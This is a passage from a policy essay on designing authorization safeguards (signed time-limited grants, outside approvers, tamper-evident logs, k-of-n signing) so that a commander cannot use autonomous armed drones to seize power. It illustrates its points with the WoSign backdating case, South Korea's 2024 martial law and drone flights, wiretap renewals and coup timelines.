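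A weapons designer could use a separate unit like Safeguard's and let another command load its limits. The unit should cut power to the weapon release but leave the motors running, since a drone that falls on a city also does harm. Safeguard needs only the drone's position, but a home exclusion zone also depends on the target's position, which the unit would have to get from the targeting software it is supposed to check.

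The unit can avoid that dependence by locking the weapons whenever a target inside the zone is within reach. If the missiles fly up to 8 km and the zone around the capital has a radius of 8 km, the weapons must lock anywhere within 16 km of the zone's centre. The locked area then covers 804 square kilometres instead of 201, and even an honest commander cannot fire from it at targets outside the zone.

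### Logs that the commander cannot rewrite

A separate unit will still accept a grant that the colonel and a disloyal approver have both signed. Other people can find out about that grant only if a record of it reaches them. An *append-only log* accepts new entries, but any change to an old one leaves a trace, because each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

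If someone alters Monday's entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change. An auditor who kept a copy of Friday's fingerprint will see that it no longer matches the one in the log.

The mathematics is of little use without the auditor, because a colonel who runs the log himself can rewrite Monday's entry and recalculate the fingerprints in seconds. The log office should send the latest fingerprint to several bodies, perhaps a court and a parliamentary committee, every hour or so. These bodies should also compare what they receive, since a dishonest log keeper could show each a different history.

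A log also omits any grant that nobody enters. To prevent such omissions, a drone can reject any grant that lacks a signed receipt from the log office showing when the office received it. If the drones count the 24 hours from that time, the colonel cannot extend a grant by misdating it.

### The certificates that WoSign backdated

In 2016 browsers generally accepted the start date on a website certificate without an outside receipt showing when it was issued. Issuers had to stop using an old hash function, SHA-1, by 1 January 2016 because it was no longer strong enough. Browsers blocked SHA-1 certificates with a later start date, but issuers set the start dates themselves. WoSign, a Chinese issuer, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016 and dated them December 2015.

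The investigation started with a different complaint. On 17 August 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then investigated in public with other security researchers. According to Google (2016), they concluded that WoSign had knowingly broken the rules to get around browser restrictions.

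Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016), a working list of the findings, estimated that more than 60 certificates were backdated. Only three had cryptographic proof of this: they contained timestamps from outside logs that were later than 1 January, so they could not have existed in December. The evidence for the others was strong but circumstantial, and WoSign could dispute it.

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) recounts that WoSign bought another certificate issuer, StartCom, without telling Mozilla, and that both companies denied the purchase and the backdating of certificates until the data proved them wrong. In October WoSign admitted to 64 backdated certificates, some caused by bugs and others issued deliberately by staff.

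Its chief executive had approved the ones that came from StartCom, as Markham (2016) noted in *WoSign*, a public discussion of the case. When another participant asked whether this was just the work of rogue employees, Markham, who worked for Mozilla, replied that "the employee in question set the policies". Internal rules and retraining do little to restrain such a person.

Mozilla punished the two companies by making Firefox reject their certificates if the start date was after 21 October 2016. This sanction again relied on dates that the companies wrote themselves, so Mozilla warned that it would immediately and permanently withdraw trust if it found more backdating. One suggested condition for readmission was that the companies enter every certificate in at least two logs they did not control, one run by Google and one by somebody else. In 2018 Chrome and Apple began to require all new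 website certificates, whoever issued them, to have signed timestamps from outside logs.

The colonel's drones could reject grants that lack an outside receipt, as the browsers do. Mozilla's sanction would be harder for the log office to copy. Mozilla changed the software on millions of computers over the internet, but drones already in the air may be out of contact, and the colonel may stop them from receiving anything that would restrain him.

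### The drone flights over Pyongyang

In a South Korean case, the people with an interest in the records were a president, a minister and several generals. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop leaflets. The South's defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gave a vague denial. His ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026).

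One record, in the wreck of a crashed drone, was outside the ministry's control. In late October, about five weeks before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, North Korea said the drone's data showed a takeoff from Baengnyeong, a South Korean island, as Asiae's *North Korea Releases Drone Records* reported. But North Korea could have forged the data and had a strong motive to embarrass the South, so the ministry could safely say nothing.

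Checking the claim would have been hard even inside the South Korean force. A whistleblower said that Lieutenant General Kim Yong-dae, head of the Drone Operations Command, sharply restricted information sharing within the command (Lee, 2025, *Drone commander felt pressure after receiving order of sending more drones*). Prosecutors later charged him with falsifying official documents and issuing and reporting false orders, according to Asiae's *Former Drone Operations Command Chief Kim Yongdae Dismissed*.

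On 12 June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison for ordering the flights. The court found that he had used the outward form of a military operation to provoke the North, according to the Korean news article *'北 무인기' 윤석열 징역 30년* (박, 2026). Yoon's lawyers argued that the drones were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons North Korea had sent across the border.

The Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to 23 years on 4 December. It ruled that the risk of a clash did not prove actual harm to the country's military interests, and that prosecutors had not sufficiently shown intent to leak secrets such as the flight routes. It also treated the flights as one act that broke two laws, so only the heavier offence determined the punishment. 박 (2026) gives these reasons in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* and adds that it was not yet clear whether either side would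 appeal.

The judges agreed with the lower court on the main point. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that they found Yoon approved the operation to create conditions for martial law, believing he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains". The former minister also received 23 years, and Kim Yong-dae received two and a half years, suspended for four. Neither report of the ruling gives the outcome of the falsification charges, so the claim that he falsified records remains an allegation.

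Requiring signatures to load the limits would probably not have stopped these flights. The chain of command wanted the drones to go where they went, and it included everyone whose signature an ordinary military system would require. An outside log might have helped more, because a parliamentary committee with a flight record from its own country could have questioned the minister in October, whereas the first verdict came 20 months after the flights. The record would have shown the route and the time but not the motive, which the court had to establish from other evidence.

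### Clocks, position signals, keys and maintenance

Even a limit that others have approved and signed depends on the drone having the correct time and position. In the original example, the colonel's maintenance unit set the clocks, but only the depot should be able to do that. Satellites can supply the time, but jamming may block them, so a sealed clock inside the hardware that enforces the limits is a better choice. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, which hardly matters for a 24-hour grant. If the clock loses power, the drone should treat its grant as expired.

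Position is harder, because no sealed part can supply it accurately for long. Young and colleagues did not consider satellite navigation reliable enough alone for safety-critical use, since buildings weaken the signals and jamming blocks them. They added a network of small ground transmitters as a second source. If the colonel runs the transmitters used for a home exclusion zone, he may be able to influence where his drones place the capital. Two sources under different commands are safer if the drone stops attacking when they disagree, but an enemy can then disarm it by disturbing either one.

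Anyone who holds enough private keys can write a valid grant, even without the formal authority to do so. Each officer should keep his key on a device that never reveals it, and nobody should hold two. Busy officers lend each other cards and passwords, and a commander who borrows his approver's card for a week can supply both signatures himself. The force also needs spare keys, because an air strike on one headquarters could otherwise leave every drone without authority, but each spare gives the plotter another person to try to recruit.

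Keys and hash functions also become less secure over time. SHA-1 was considered secure when engineers adopted it, but it no longer is. Drones that stay in service for 20 years will probably need their keys or hash functions replaced at least once, so someone must have the power to install new keys and new checking software. Two institutions outside the commander's control could share this power, so that neither can replace the keys alone.

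Maintenance gives the colonel's own technicians the most regular access. They need to repair engines and sensors, and in a war they may have to change the targeting software every week. Their access is tolerable because a separate unit enforces the limits, and they can do all this work without opening it. If that unit fails, they send it to a depot under another command and install a sealed replacement.

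Inspectors can check the seals and compare a fingerprint of the unit's software with the approved one. A dedicated chip should calculate the fingerprint, since altered software could return the approved fingerprint instead of its own. The inspectors don't need to examine every drone. If the colonel has altered 8 of his 40, a random check of 5 will find at least one about 69% of the time, and a check of 10 about 92% of the time. If he has altered only one, a check of 10 has a 25% chance of finding it, but one drone is much less useful to him. The inspectors must choose the drones themselves and arrive without notice. They must also report to someone who can cut off the colonel's supplies or his access to the depot.

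### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense directive covers several of these points, but it is written to guard against outsiders and accidents. A weapon could meet the directive's anti-tamper rule by keeping out enemy hackers and still let the commander's own technicians change its limits.

The directive also requires technologies and data sources that are auditable by "relevant personnel", a term it does not define. The colonel's staff may well count as relevant. The requirement does not give access to a court, a legislature or even another command, and it does not call for a log that the commander cannot alter.

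The rules on later changes are more useful. After a weapon's initial operational testing, further changes must undergo suitable tests to ensure they have not degraded "critical safety features". If the department classed fixed maximums and exclusion zones as such features, testers outside the colonel's unit would have a reason to examine every update that affected those limits.

The three senior officials who review a new weapon before fielding must also verify that the anti-tamper measures are in place. The deputy secretary's waiver can remove this check, but the duty to design the measures would remain.

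Another provision requires the same officials to see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as mistaking ambulances for trucks. This requirement is sensible, and it is compatible with fixed limits if the fast process can change only the targeting software and changes to the limits need signatures from outside the command. The department could write that distinction into the directive and extend "unauthorized parties" to include a commander who changes a limit without the required approval.

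## Make each renewal depend on someone the commander does not control

With a 24-hour maximum, signed grants and a sealed clock, the colonel's drones stop attacking after a day unless they receive a new grant. Whoever signs that grant with him therefore decides whether they continue. An *outside approver* is a person or body that must consent to a renewal and that the commander can neither order nor replace. If the second signer is an outside approver, the colonel's residual time is at most the 24 hours on his last grant.

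### What a fresh authorization needs

A renewal should start with a new request. The colonel should say which drones he wants to keep in action, where and for how long, what they did under the last grant, and why an operator could not choose the targets instead. He should also list his earlier requests for the same drones, including any that were refused, so that he can't take a rejected request to a second approver who doesn't know about the rejection.

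The approver then needs information that did not come from the colonel. Suppose the colonel reports in his renewal request that his drones destroyed six enemy vehicles near the border. The depot that reloads the drones downloads their attack records, which place all six attacks beside a police barracks. An approver who had read only the request would probably have signed it.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, who reviews ministers' authorizations for the country's signals intelligence agency, receives a fairly full file. In the Government of Canada's *Decision and Reasons*, a 2025 ruling on a cybersecurity authorization, the minister confirmed that he had passed on everything he had seen. The file contained the agency's application with fourteen annexes and a report on the previous year's results. That guards against a minister who holds something back, but most of the file came from the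 agency that wanted the authorization, and someone plotting to abuse an authorization could also write a very thorough file.

If the approver does nothing, the grant should end. South Korea's martial law of December 2024, by contrast, stayed in force until the National Assembly voted to lift it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police and voted about two and a half hours after President Yoon's declaration. If martial law had needed their consent to continue past midnight, blocking the vote would have ended it.

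Finally, the colonel must not choose the approver. Suppose each of ten officers would join a plot with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and a grant needs two of their signatures. If the rules name the two signers in advance, the chance that both would join is 4%. If the colonel can pick any two and knows whom to ask, he needs only two willing officers among the ten, and the chance of that is 62%.

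### Wiretaps and the 30-day order

A 1976 law lets the president of the United States declare a national emergency, which ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times.

Under American law, a judge decides whether investigators can renew a wiretap. Police and federal agents need a judge's order to listen to a suspect's calls, and the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* limits each order to 30 days. For an extension, they must apply again under oath, and the judge must again find probable cause and that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. The applicants must describe the results so far, or explain why there are none, and disclose previous applications that involved the same people or places.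 The judge can demand more evidence and order progress reports while the wiretap order is in force.

The 30 days start when the agents first listen or 10 days after the order, whichever comes first. An order therefore ends at most 40 days after the judge issues it. This is the earlier formula *R* = *w* + *D*, with a delay *w* of 10 days and a duration *D* of 30 days.

The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorized wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. Original orders and extensions both averaged 30 days. The U.S. Courts reported 1,388 extensions for 2023 and 1,600 for 2024. The drop in 2025 is weak evidence that judges became stricter, since wiretaps themselves fell by 24%, partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog the year before.

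Installed wiretaps ran for 47 days on average, but judges in California extended one order ten times, for 330 days in all. Outside renewal gave a judge ten chances to end that wiretap, though limiting the total duration requires a cumulative cap.

Refusals are very rare. The 2025 report's summary does not count them, but the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519* lists 30,694 applications and 30,686 authorizations from 2005 to 2015, a difference of eight, or about one in 3,800. An older table, the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2519*, records three denials among 11,615 applications from 1989 to 1999. Neither table shows how often judges refused an extension.

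### What near-total approval can show

A judge who signs everything would produce these numbers, but so would a judge whom agents know to be strict, because they would not file weak applications.

Some evidence suggests that weak applications are screened out before they reach a judge. Federal agents first need the Justice Department's permission to apply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*, their affidavit must show that someone used the phone or premises within 21 days of that permission. An application based on older evidence should fail at this stage and never appear in the courts' figures.

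Better evidence comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to review requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. In an April 2026 letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice counted the court's 2025 decisions in two ways. The first count covers final applications. The government filed 250 for electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in all of them, modifying eight of the orders. But the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before the final application, and the court's staff may object to it. The second count compares the outcomes with those drafts. Of 257 applications, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

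So the court changed or refused 39% of the drafts and almost none of the final versions. The letter does not describe the changes, so some may have been trivial. Still, anyone who looked only at final applications would have missed nearly all the court's influence.

A designer can't judge from the approval rate alone whether an approver is paying attention. It would be better to test this directly by having an inspector occasionally send the approver a request with a planted flaw, such as a geofence that reaches into the capital. The request would be signed with a key that the drones don't accept, so approving it would have no effect on them. An approver who signs four out of ten of these requests isn't reading them.

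The comparison with wiretaps has a serious weakness. Police usually want evidence they can use in court, and a recording made without a judge's order is worthless there. They also tend to need the phone company, which will ask for the order. A plotter does not need admissible evidence, so the drone itself has to check for the approver's signature, as the phone company checks for the order, and reject any grant that lacks it.

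### Execute orders that outlive their purpose

The American armed forces begin an operation with an execute order, or EXORD. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it at the direction of the secretary of defense, according to FAS's *U.S. Military Given Secret “Execute Order” on Cyber Operations* (2014). These orders are the nearest existing equivalent to a grant of engagement authority, though they cover whole missions.

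*Ode To The EXORD* (Auchenbach, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how badly the Pentagon maintains its execute orders (EXORDs). Staff have had trouble finding the current version of an order, and some orders stayed active after the situation, the mission or even the enemy had changed. Commanders avoid revising orders because they fear that civilian officials would use a revision to take authority away. The report relies on officials' experience and gives no count of outdated orders.

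Commanders fear and avoid outside review, which suggests that it constrains them. They can avoid it because an EXORD usually continues until somebody changes it. If the order lapsed instead, a commander would have to ask for review to keep his authority.

Auchenbach proposes something close to this for missions that respond to a crisis. The order would expire unless the secretary of defense deliberately extended it. This would help against a commander who lets an old mission drift, but it would not restrain the secretary or the president, who would be renewing their own order. Long-running missions would not expire this way and would get only an annual review.

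The White House has also tried approving operations one at a time, leaving old orders in force but withholding permission for each operation until several agencies had reviewed the plan. This held commanders back, but according to Auchenbach it also strained scarce special forces and surveillance aircraft when an opportunity was brief. Some commanders responded by seeking broader authority in advance, and an outside approver of drone grants should expect the same request.

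Secrecy is another way to avoid review. The chairman issued a classified order on cyber operations in June 2013, and FAS learned of it from an Air Force instruction dated March 2014. Auchenbach adds that officials in several administrations avoided putting spoken orders in writing, partly to escape congressional oversight. A drone can't carry out a spoken grant, so using machines makes oversight easier here, provided that they reject any grant without a receipt from the outside log.

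### Renewal when the drones are out of reach

A drone cannot act on a renewal it has not received. Suppose a grant ends at 06:00, the approver signs a renewal at 05:00, and the enemy jams the link until noon. Drones in the air stop attacking at 06:00, but those that return to the depot can receive the renewal by cable and leave again.

The previous version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, replaced in 2023, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected if they lost contact. A fully autonomous weapon that loses contact may continue, but only on authority already stored on board.

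If the colonel expects a blackout, the approver can sign a longer first grant, as with the crewless submarine. The extra hours add to residual time, so the colonel should have to explain why he expects the blackout.

If the extra hours start when the drone loses contact, the colonel can trigger them by switching off his own transmitter, because the drone can't tell that silence from enemy jamming. Extra authority that depends on lost contact should therefore be limited to areas where a plotter has little use for it, such as the site of a sea battle far from home.

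A renewal is also short. Three signatures and a log receipt come to about 2,000 bits with a common modern signature scheme. A long-range transmitter that sends only 200 bits a second could deliver them in about ten seconds. The drone only has to receive the message, so it needn't reveal its position. The approvers could broadcast renewals this way even after the enemy had jammed the faster links. The transmitter should not belong to the colonel, who could otherwise block a message that shortens his grant.

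The time the approver takes to decide also limits how many hours of results each renewal can be judged on. If a decision takes six hours and loading takes one, the colonel must ask by the seventeenth hour of a 24-hour grant to avoid a gap, so the approver judges the renewal on at most 17 hours of results. With 12-hour grants, the limit is five hours.

### Two-person rules and k-of-n approval

Nuclear forces have long used a *two-person rule*, under which no one may handle or launch a weapon alone. Two officers in an American missile control center must act together to launch, and their switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another center must act as well. The rule stops a lone officer who has gone mad or changed sides, but not a president, because the officers' job is to carry out the president's orders.

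The rule generalizes to *k-of-n approval*, in which a grant needs signatures from any *k* of *n* approvers. Two-of-three approval, for example, still works when one approver is asleep. The directive's senior review of new autonomous weapons is a three-of-three rule, but all three reviewers work for the Department of Defense.

Suppose each approver would join a plot with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a plotter gets his *k* signatures is

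*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. With three approvers and *p* = 0.2, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if all three must sign. If any two are enough, it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

Requiring more signatures also makes it harder for an honest commander to get them. The last column below assumes that he can reach each approver in time with probability 0.9, again independently, and that everyone he reaches agrees.

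| Signatures needed | A plotter gets them: independent loyalties | A plotter gets them: identical loyalties | An honest commander gets them in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 20% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 72.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 91.9% |

Requiring approval from four of five people is better on both counts than requiring it from three of three, if their loyalties are independent. But it adds two more people who know the plans and whose keys somebody must protect.

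The column for identical loyalties is the worrying one, because when approvers always decide alike, the chance stays at 20% however many of them must sign. Three approvers who were cadets together, owe their posts to the same minister and expect to rise or fall with him will tend to join or refuse as a group.

Partial dependence among the approvers greatly weakens a rule requiring all three signatures. Suppose the three decide as a group half the time and independently the other half. The chance that all three sign is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%, the same as for two-of-three approval with independent approvers. If they decide as a group only a tenth of the time, the chance is still 2.7%, more than three times the 0.8% for approvers who always decide independently.

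Loyal approvers can also fail together, since all three may sign in good faith after reading the same false briefing. The 0.2 probability should therefore include deception and fear as well as disloyalty, and approvers should have different sources of information as well as different employers. Nobody can measure these probabilities for real officers, but the calculation is useful for comparing designs. It suggests that choosing a third approver from a different institution often helps more than adding a fourth from the same one.

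These figures cover a single renewal. An approver who has joined the plot will probably sign again the next day, so daily renewal doesn't multiply the obstacles, but it does give people time to reconsider. If there is a 10% chance each day that a required approver backs out, the plotter gets ten renewals in a row only 35% of the time.

Designers can build *k*-of-*n* approval into a drone in two ways. The simpler way is to store all *n* public keys and have the drone count valid signatures from different people. The other is to split a single private key into shares, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. For *k* = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each approver holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two approvers can combine their points to recover the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. In the basic method, whoever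 combines the shares gets the whole key and could sign alone afterwards, so separate signatures are safer here.

### Who could serve as approver

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for someone on duty with a prepared request.

| Approver | Whom the approver is independent of | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another command | The colonel, but not the defense minister or the president | Minutes | Strong |
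| Civilian ministry | The generals, but not the head of government | An hour or more | Strong |
| Court | All of them, if judges have secure tenure | Hours with a duty judge, days with a full hearing | Strong if few judges have access |
| Legislative committee | The executive, if opposition members have a real vote | Hours to days | Weaker, as members and staff may leak |

Another command is the natural choice for speed, because its officers understand the request and are awake at 03:00. Ghiotto (2025) also gives a legal argument for relying on soldiers, using the case of a president who orders the army to stage a coup and is immune from prosecution for official acts under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling. The order would still be unlawful, and service members must disobey unlawful orders, so Ghiotto argues that the military should be the final check. That may well be right, but a duty to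 disobey is most useful when an order is obviously illegal, and a request to renew a grant "for the security of the capital" might look ordinary. The president can also replace the officer.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would gather drone expertise in one headquarters, which could leave the United States with fewer suitable officers. A regional command could still approve the new command's grants if it kept enough people who can understand them.

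Requiring a civilian ministry to approve each renewal would help against a general who plots on his own. It would add little against a plot led by the president or prime minister, who in most countries can dismiss that ministry's minister as well as the defense minister.

A court is the strongest choice to approve renewals. Judges already rule on secret surveillance, and a duty judge can answer at night. But judges know little about air defense and may defer to the soldier asking. In the United States, a judge's veto over attacks abroad would also conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. A veto over attacks at home is easier to justify because Congress has restricted the army's role in domestic law enforcement since 1878.

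Legislatures are slower, though some control the use of force. The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it sends armed troops abroad. Its application must state the area, the maximum number of soldiers and the planned duration, much as a grant does. Most mandates last about a year. If danger is imminent, the government can act first and seek consent afterwards, but it must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. American courts might strike down a similar veto held by a congressional committee, given the *Chadha* ruling.

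A year is far too long for a drone grant to last, but a parliament cannot renew grants every day. The legislature can instead set a broad mandate for months at a time, while a small panel renews daily grants that cannot exceed it. For attacks abroad, the panel might be two officers from different commands and a civilian, with any two signatures enough to renew a grant. For attacks at home, every grant could also need a judge's approval.

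### If the commander dismisses the approver

In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. Attorney General Elliot Richardson refused to do it and resigned. Richardson's deputy also refused and left. Robert Bork, the third in line, signed the order the same evening. The rules required someone other than Nixon to dismiss Cox, but Nixon could keep going down the line of succession until someone agreed.

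The following year, according to Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to send him any order that came directly from President Nixon, so that he could decide whether they should follow it. Schlesinger was worried about Nixon's emotional state and about nuclear weapons in particular. He had made himself an approver, but Nixon could have dismissed him at any time, and the arrangement depended on officers calling Schlesinger first.

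A fixed term helps keep an approver independent, as does a rule that only the legislature or a court can remove them. In the United States, an official inside the executive branch may be hard to protect. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of a consumer protection agency at will. Federal judges have stronger protection because they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them.

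The drones can enforce some of this themselves. A dismissed approver can still sign until somebody removes their public key from the drones, and a successor cannot sign until somebody adds a new one. If only the office that holds the signing key can make these changes, and they take 30 days, a president who dismisses an approver must wait 30 days before a replacement can sign. The drawback is that a corrupt or incompetent approver can also keep signing for 30 days. If renewal requires four of five approvers, the other four can work around that person, but only if all of them agree.

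The threshold should be a fixed number of signatures, such as four. If renewal instead requires four-fifths of the approvers in office, a plotter can empty four of the five seats and keep one friend to sign. With a fixed number, each seat he empties leaves fewer people who can sign, so renewal gets harder. Vacancies also make renewal harder for an honest commander, so a legislature that neglects to fill them could disarm its own forces.

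### Emergency override

A commander may need to act before the approver answers. Wiretap law has an exception for similar cases. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, a specially designated officer can start listening at once and apply to a judge within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the listening must stop, and the U.S. Code treats the recordings as illegally obtained.

Approval after the event works tolerably for wiretaps because a court can keep the recordings out of a trial, but it works badly for weapons because nobody can undo an attack. The law therefore has to limit the damage beforehand. The commander's small reserve of extra hours is a good form of override because he can't refill it himself. He should never be able to use it to open a home exclusion zone, and any use should immediately alert every approver and the log office.

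Another approach, riskier than it looks, is to require fewer signatures in an emergency. With five independent approvers and *p* = 0.2, a plotter has a 0.7% chance of finding four who will sign and a 26% chance of finding two. If declaring an emergency reduces the requirement from four to two, he will declare one. Requiring three signatures instead would limit his chance to 5.8%.

The person who declares an emergency should therefore not be the person who benefits from it. Even then, a leader can try to create the emergency first. The Seoul courts found that Yoon did this with the drone flights over Pyongyang.

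### If an enemy cuts off or kills the approver

An enemy who learned that four people must sign each day's grants could stop the drones within 24 hours, without fighting at the front, by bombing the signers' offices or cutting their cables. A commander who wanted to get rid of his approvers could do the same and blame the enemy.

The designer has to decide whether a grant continues or ends when the approvers don't answer. If it continues, a plotter gains by silencing them, and if it ends, the enemy does. Software at the front cannot tell who silenced them, but location can help. An invader usually wants the drones to stop operating at the border or at sea, while a plotter wants them to keep operating in the capital. When the approvers don't answer, the software could therefore extend the grant once, for perhaps 48 hours, in named areas abroad or along the front, and end it everywhere else.

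This doesn't work when the front line runs through a country's own cities, as in Ukraine. The approvers might then have to open districts in advance and accept that a plotter could use the same permission until it expired.

Deputies reduce the need for such exceptions. Each approver could have two, in different cities, chosen by the institution that chose the approver. A deputy's key should become valid only after the approver has missed, say, two scheduled check-ins and three other approvers have confirmed the absence. The colonel's word should not be enough, because he could falsely report that a judge had died. With five approvers, this adds ten people whom an enemy could locate or a plotter could recruit, so the deputies need the same protection from dismissal as the approvers.

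Britain prepares for the death of its whole government by giving authority in advance. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the nuclear missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the state. That suits a submarine because its human crew would look for signs that the government still existed before they opened the letter. A drone could check only by radio, and a plotter may control the transmitter.

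Approvers also need protection from threats. An approver under threat could enter a duress code instead of her usual one, making the device produce a signature that looks normal but that the drones reject. Whoever threatened her would find out when he tried to load the grant, perhaps an hour later, and she would be in danger again. Keeping the approvers in separate places, with guards who answer to different institutions, would cost more but probably protect them better.

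## Test the arrangement against an attempt to seize power

Every limit on the colonel's drones can work as designed and still leave him enough time to seize power. To measure that time, an assessor can assume that the colonel is the plotter and that he starts just after a renewal. She then works out how long the drones can go on attacking and which places they can reach. To judge whether a result such as 24 hours is short enough, she needs to know how long it takes to seize power.

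### How long coups take

No coup dataset seems to record how many hours each attempt lasted. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts by soldiers or officials to unseat a country's leader, of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". After an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they added it to their list and gave themselves a week to record the outcome.

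The figures exclude 52 cases in which a leader already in office seized extra powers. This is usually called a self-coup, and Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* applies the term to President Yoon's martial law. The figures are therefore a better guide to coups plotted by military officers than to those plotted by presidents.

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* helps explain why many coups end quickly. Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken part in coups or resisted them. According to Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most said their own politics had mattered little. They had joined the side they expected to win because they did not want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. A plotter therefore tries to convince other officers that he has already won, usually by seizing the main broadcaster and a few famous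 buildings.

The table gives rough durations for four attempts, all of which failed.

| Attempt | Time until it was decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | Three to four days | The emperor opposed the rebels and their soldiers deserted |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Three days | The plotters called off an attack on parliament |
| Turkey, July 2016 | One night | Crowds and loyal forces stopped the rebels |
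| South Korea, December 2024 | Two and a half hours to the vote, six to the end of martial law | Parliament voted and the president gave in |

A 24-hour grant would have covered all of the Turkish and South Korean attempts and about a third of the Soviet one. Successful coups may be even quicker. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh says that stronger plotters take power faster and with less violence.

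The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the Soviet plotters had the support of the top officers and still failed. Boris Yeltsin's side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters. According to Singh, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on parliament. A plotter with 40 drones would have much less reason to fear disobedience.

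Singh's theory fits Turkey less well. The rebels there took over a major television station and announced that they were in control, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that civilians can matter more than Singh allows. They would probably matter less against drones, which have no crew on board for a crowd to deter.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

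Yoon declared martial law on television at about 22:28. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. Lawmakers who had got past the police voted about an hour later to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

The soldiers could have arrived sooner, but their helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* puts the helicopters' arrival at 23:40, so his refusals delayed them by 54 minutes at most. That was a large part of the time the lawmakers had. In effect, Seoul's airspace was a home exclusion zone controlled by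 a man who was not in the plot.

Other officers say they held back too. Gwak Jong-geun, who headed the Army Special Warfare Command, told a parliamentary committee that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had stopped it because he judged it wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* adds that he had received a mission two days earlier to secure six places, including the Assembly. He was defending his own conduct, so his account needs some caution.

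Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is a stronger reason for caution. He became known for telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors have since charged him with taking part in the insurrection and say his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders". They allege that he relayed the order to deploy. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told the units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take their batons.

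Whatever a court decides about Cho, the soldiers as a whole were reluctant. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes troops who hesitated in front of unarmed citizens, which gave the lawmakers time to gather. An assessor can consider the same night with the colonel's 40 drones in place of the soldiers. If Yoon had set their limits himself, nothing would have slowed them. A 24-hour grant would have lasted the whole night, and a six-hour grant issued with the declaration would have expired at 04:28, about when he gave in. An exclusion zone over the Assembly would have protected the lawmakers from the start.

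Yoon also seems to have thought about renewal. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, a military official named Oh testified that he heard Yoon say on the phone that the troops should keep trying to get in even if the Assembly voted to end martial law. Yoon reportedly said he could declare it two or three more times. Another South Korean president ignored such a vote in 1952, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The Assembly's power to end martial law worked in 2024 because the army, police and officials complied. Drones that stop unless an outsider renews their grant would stop without such cooperation.

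### Seizing power and keeping it

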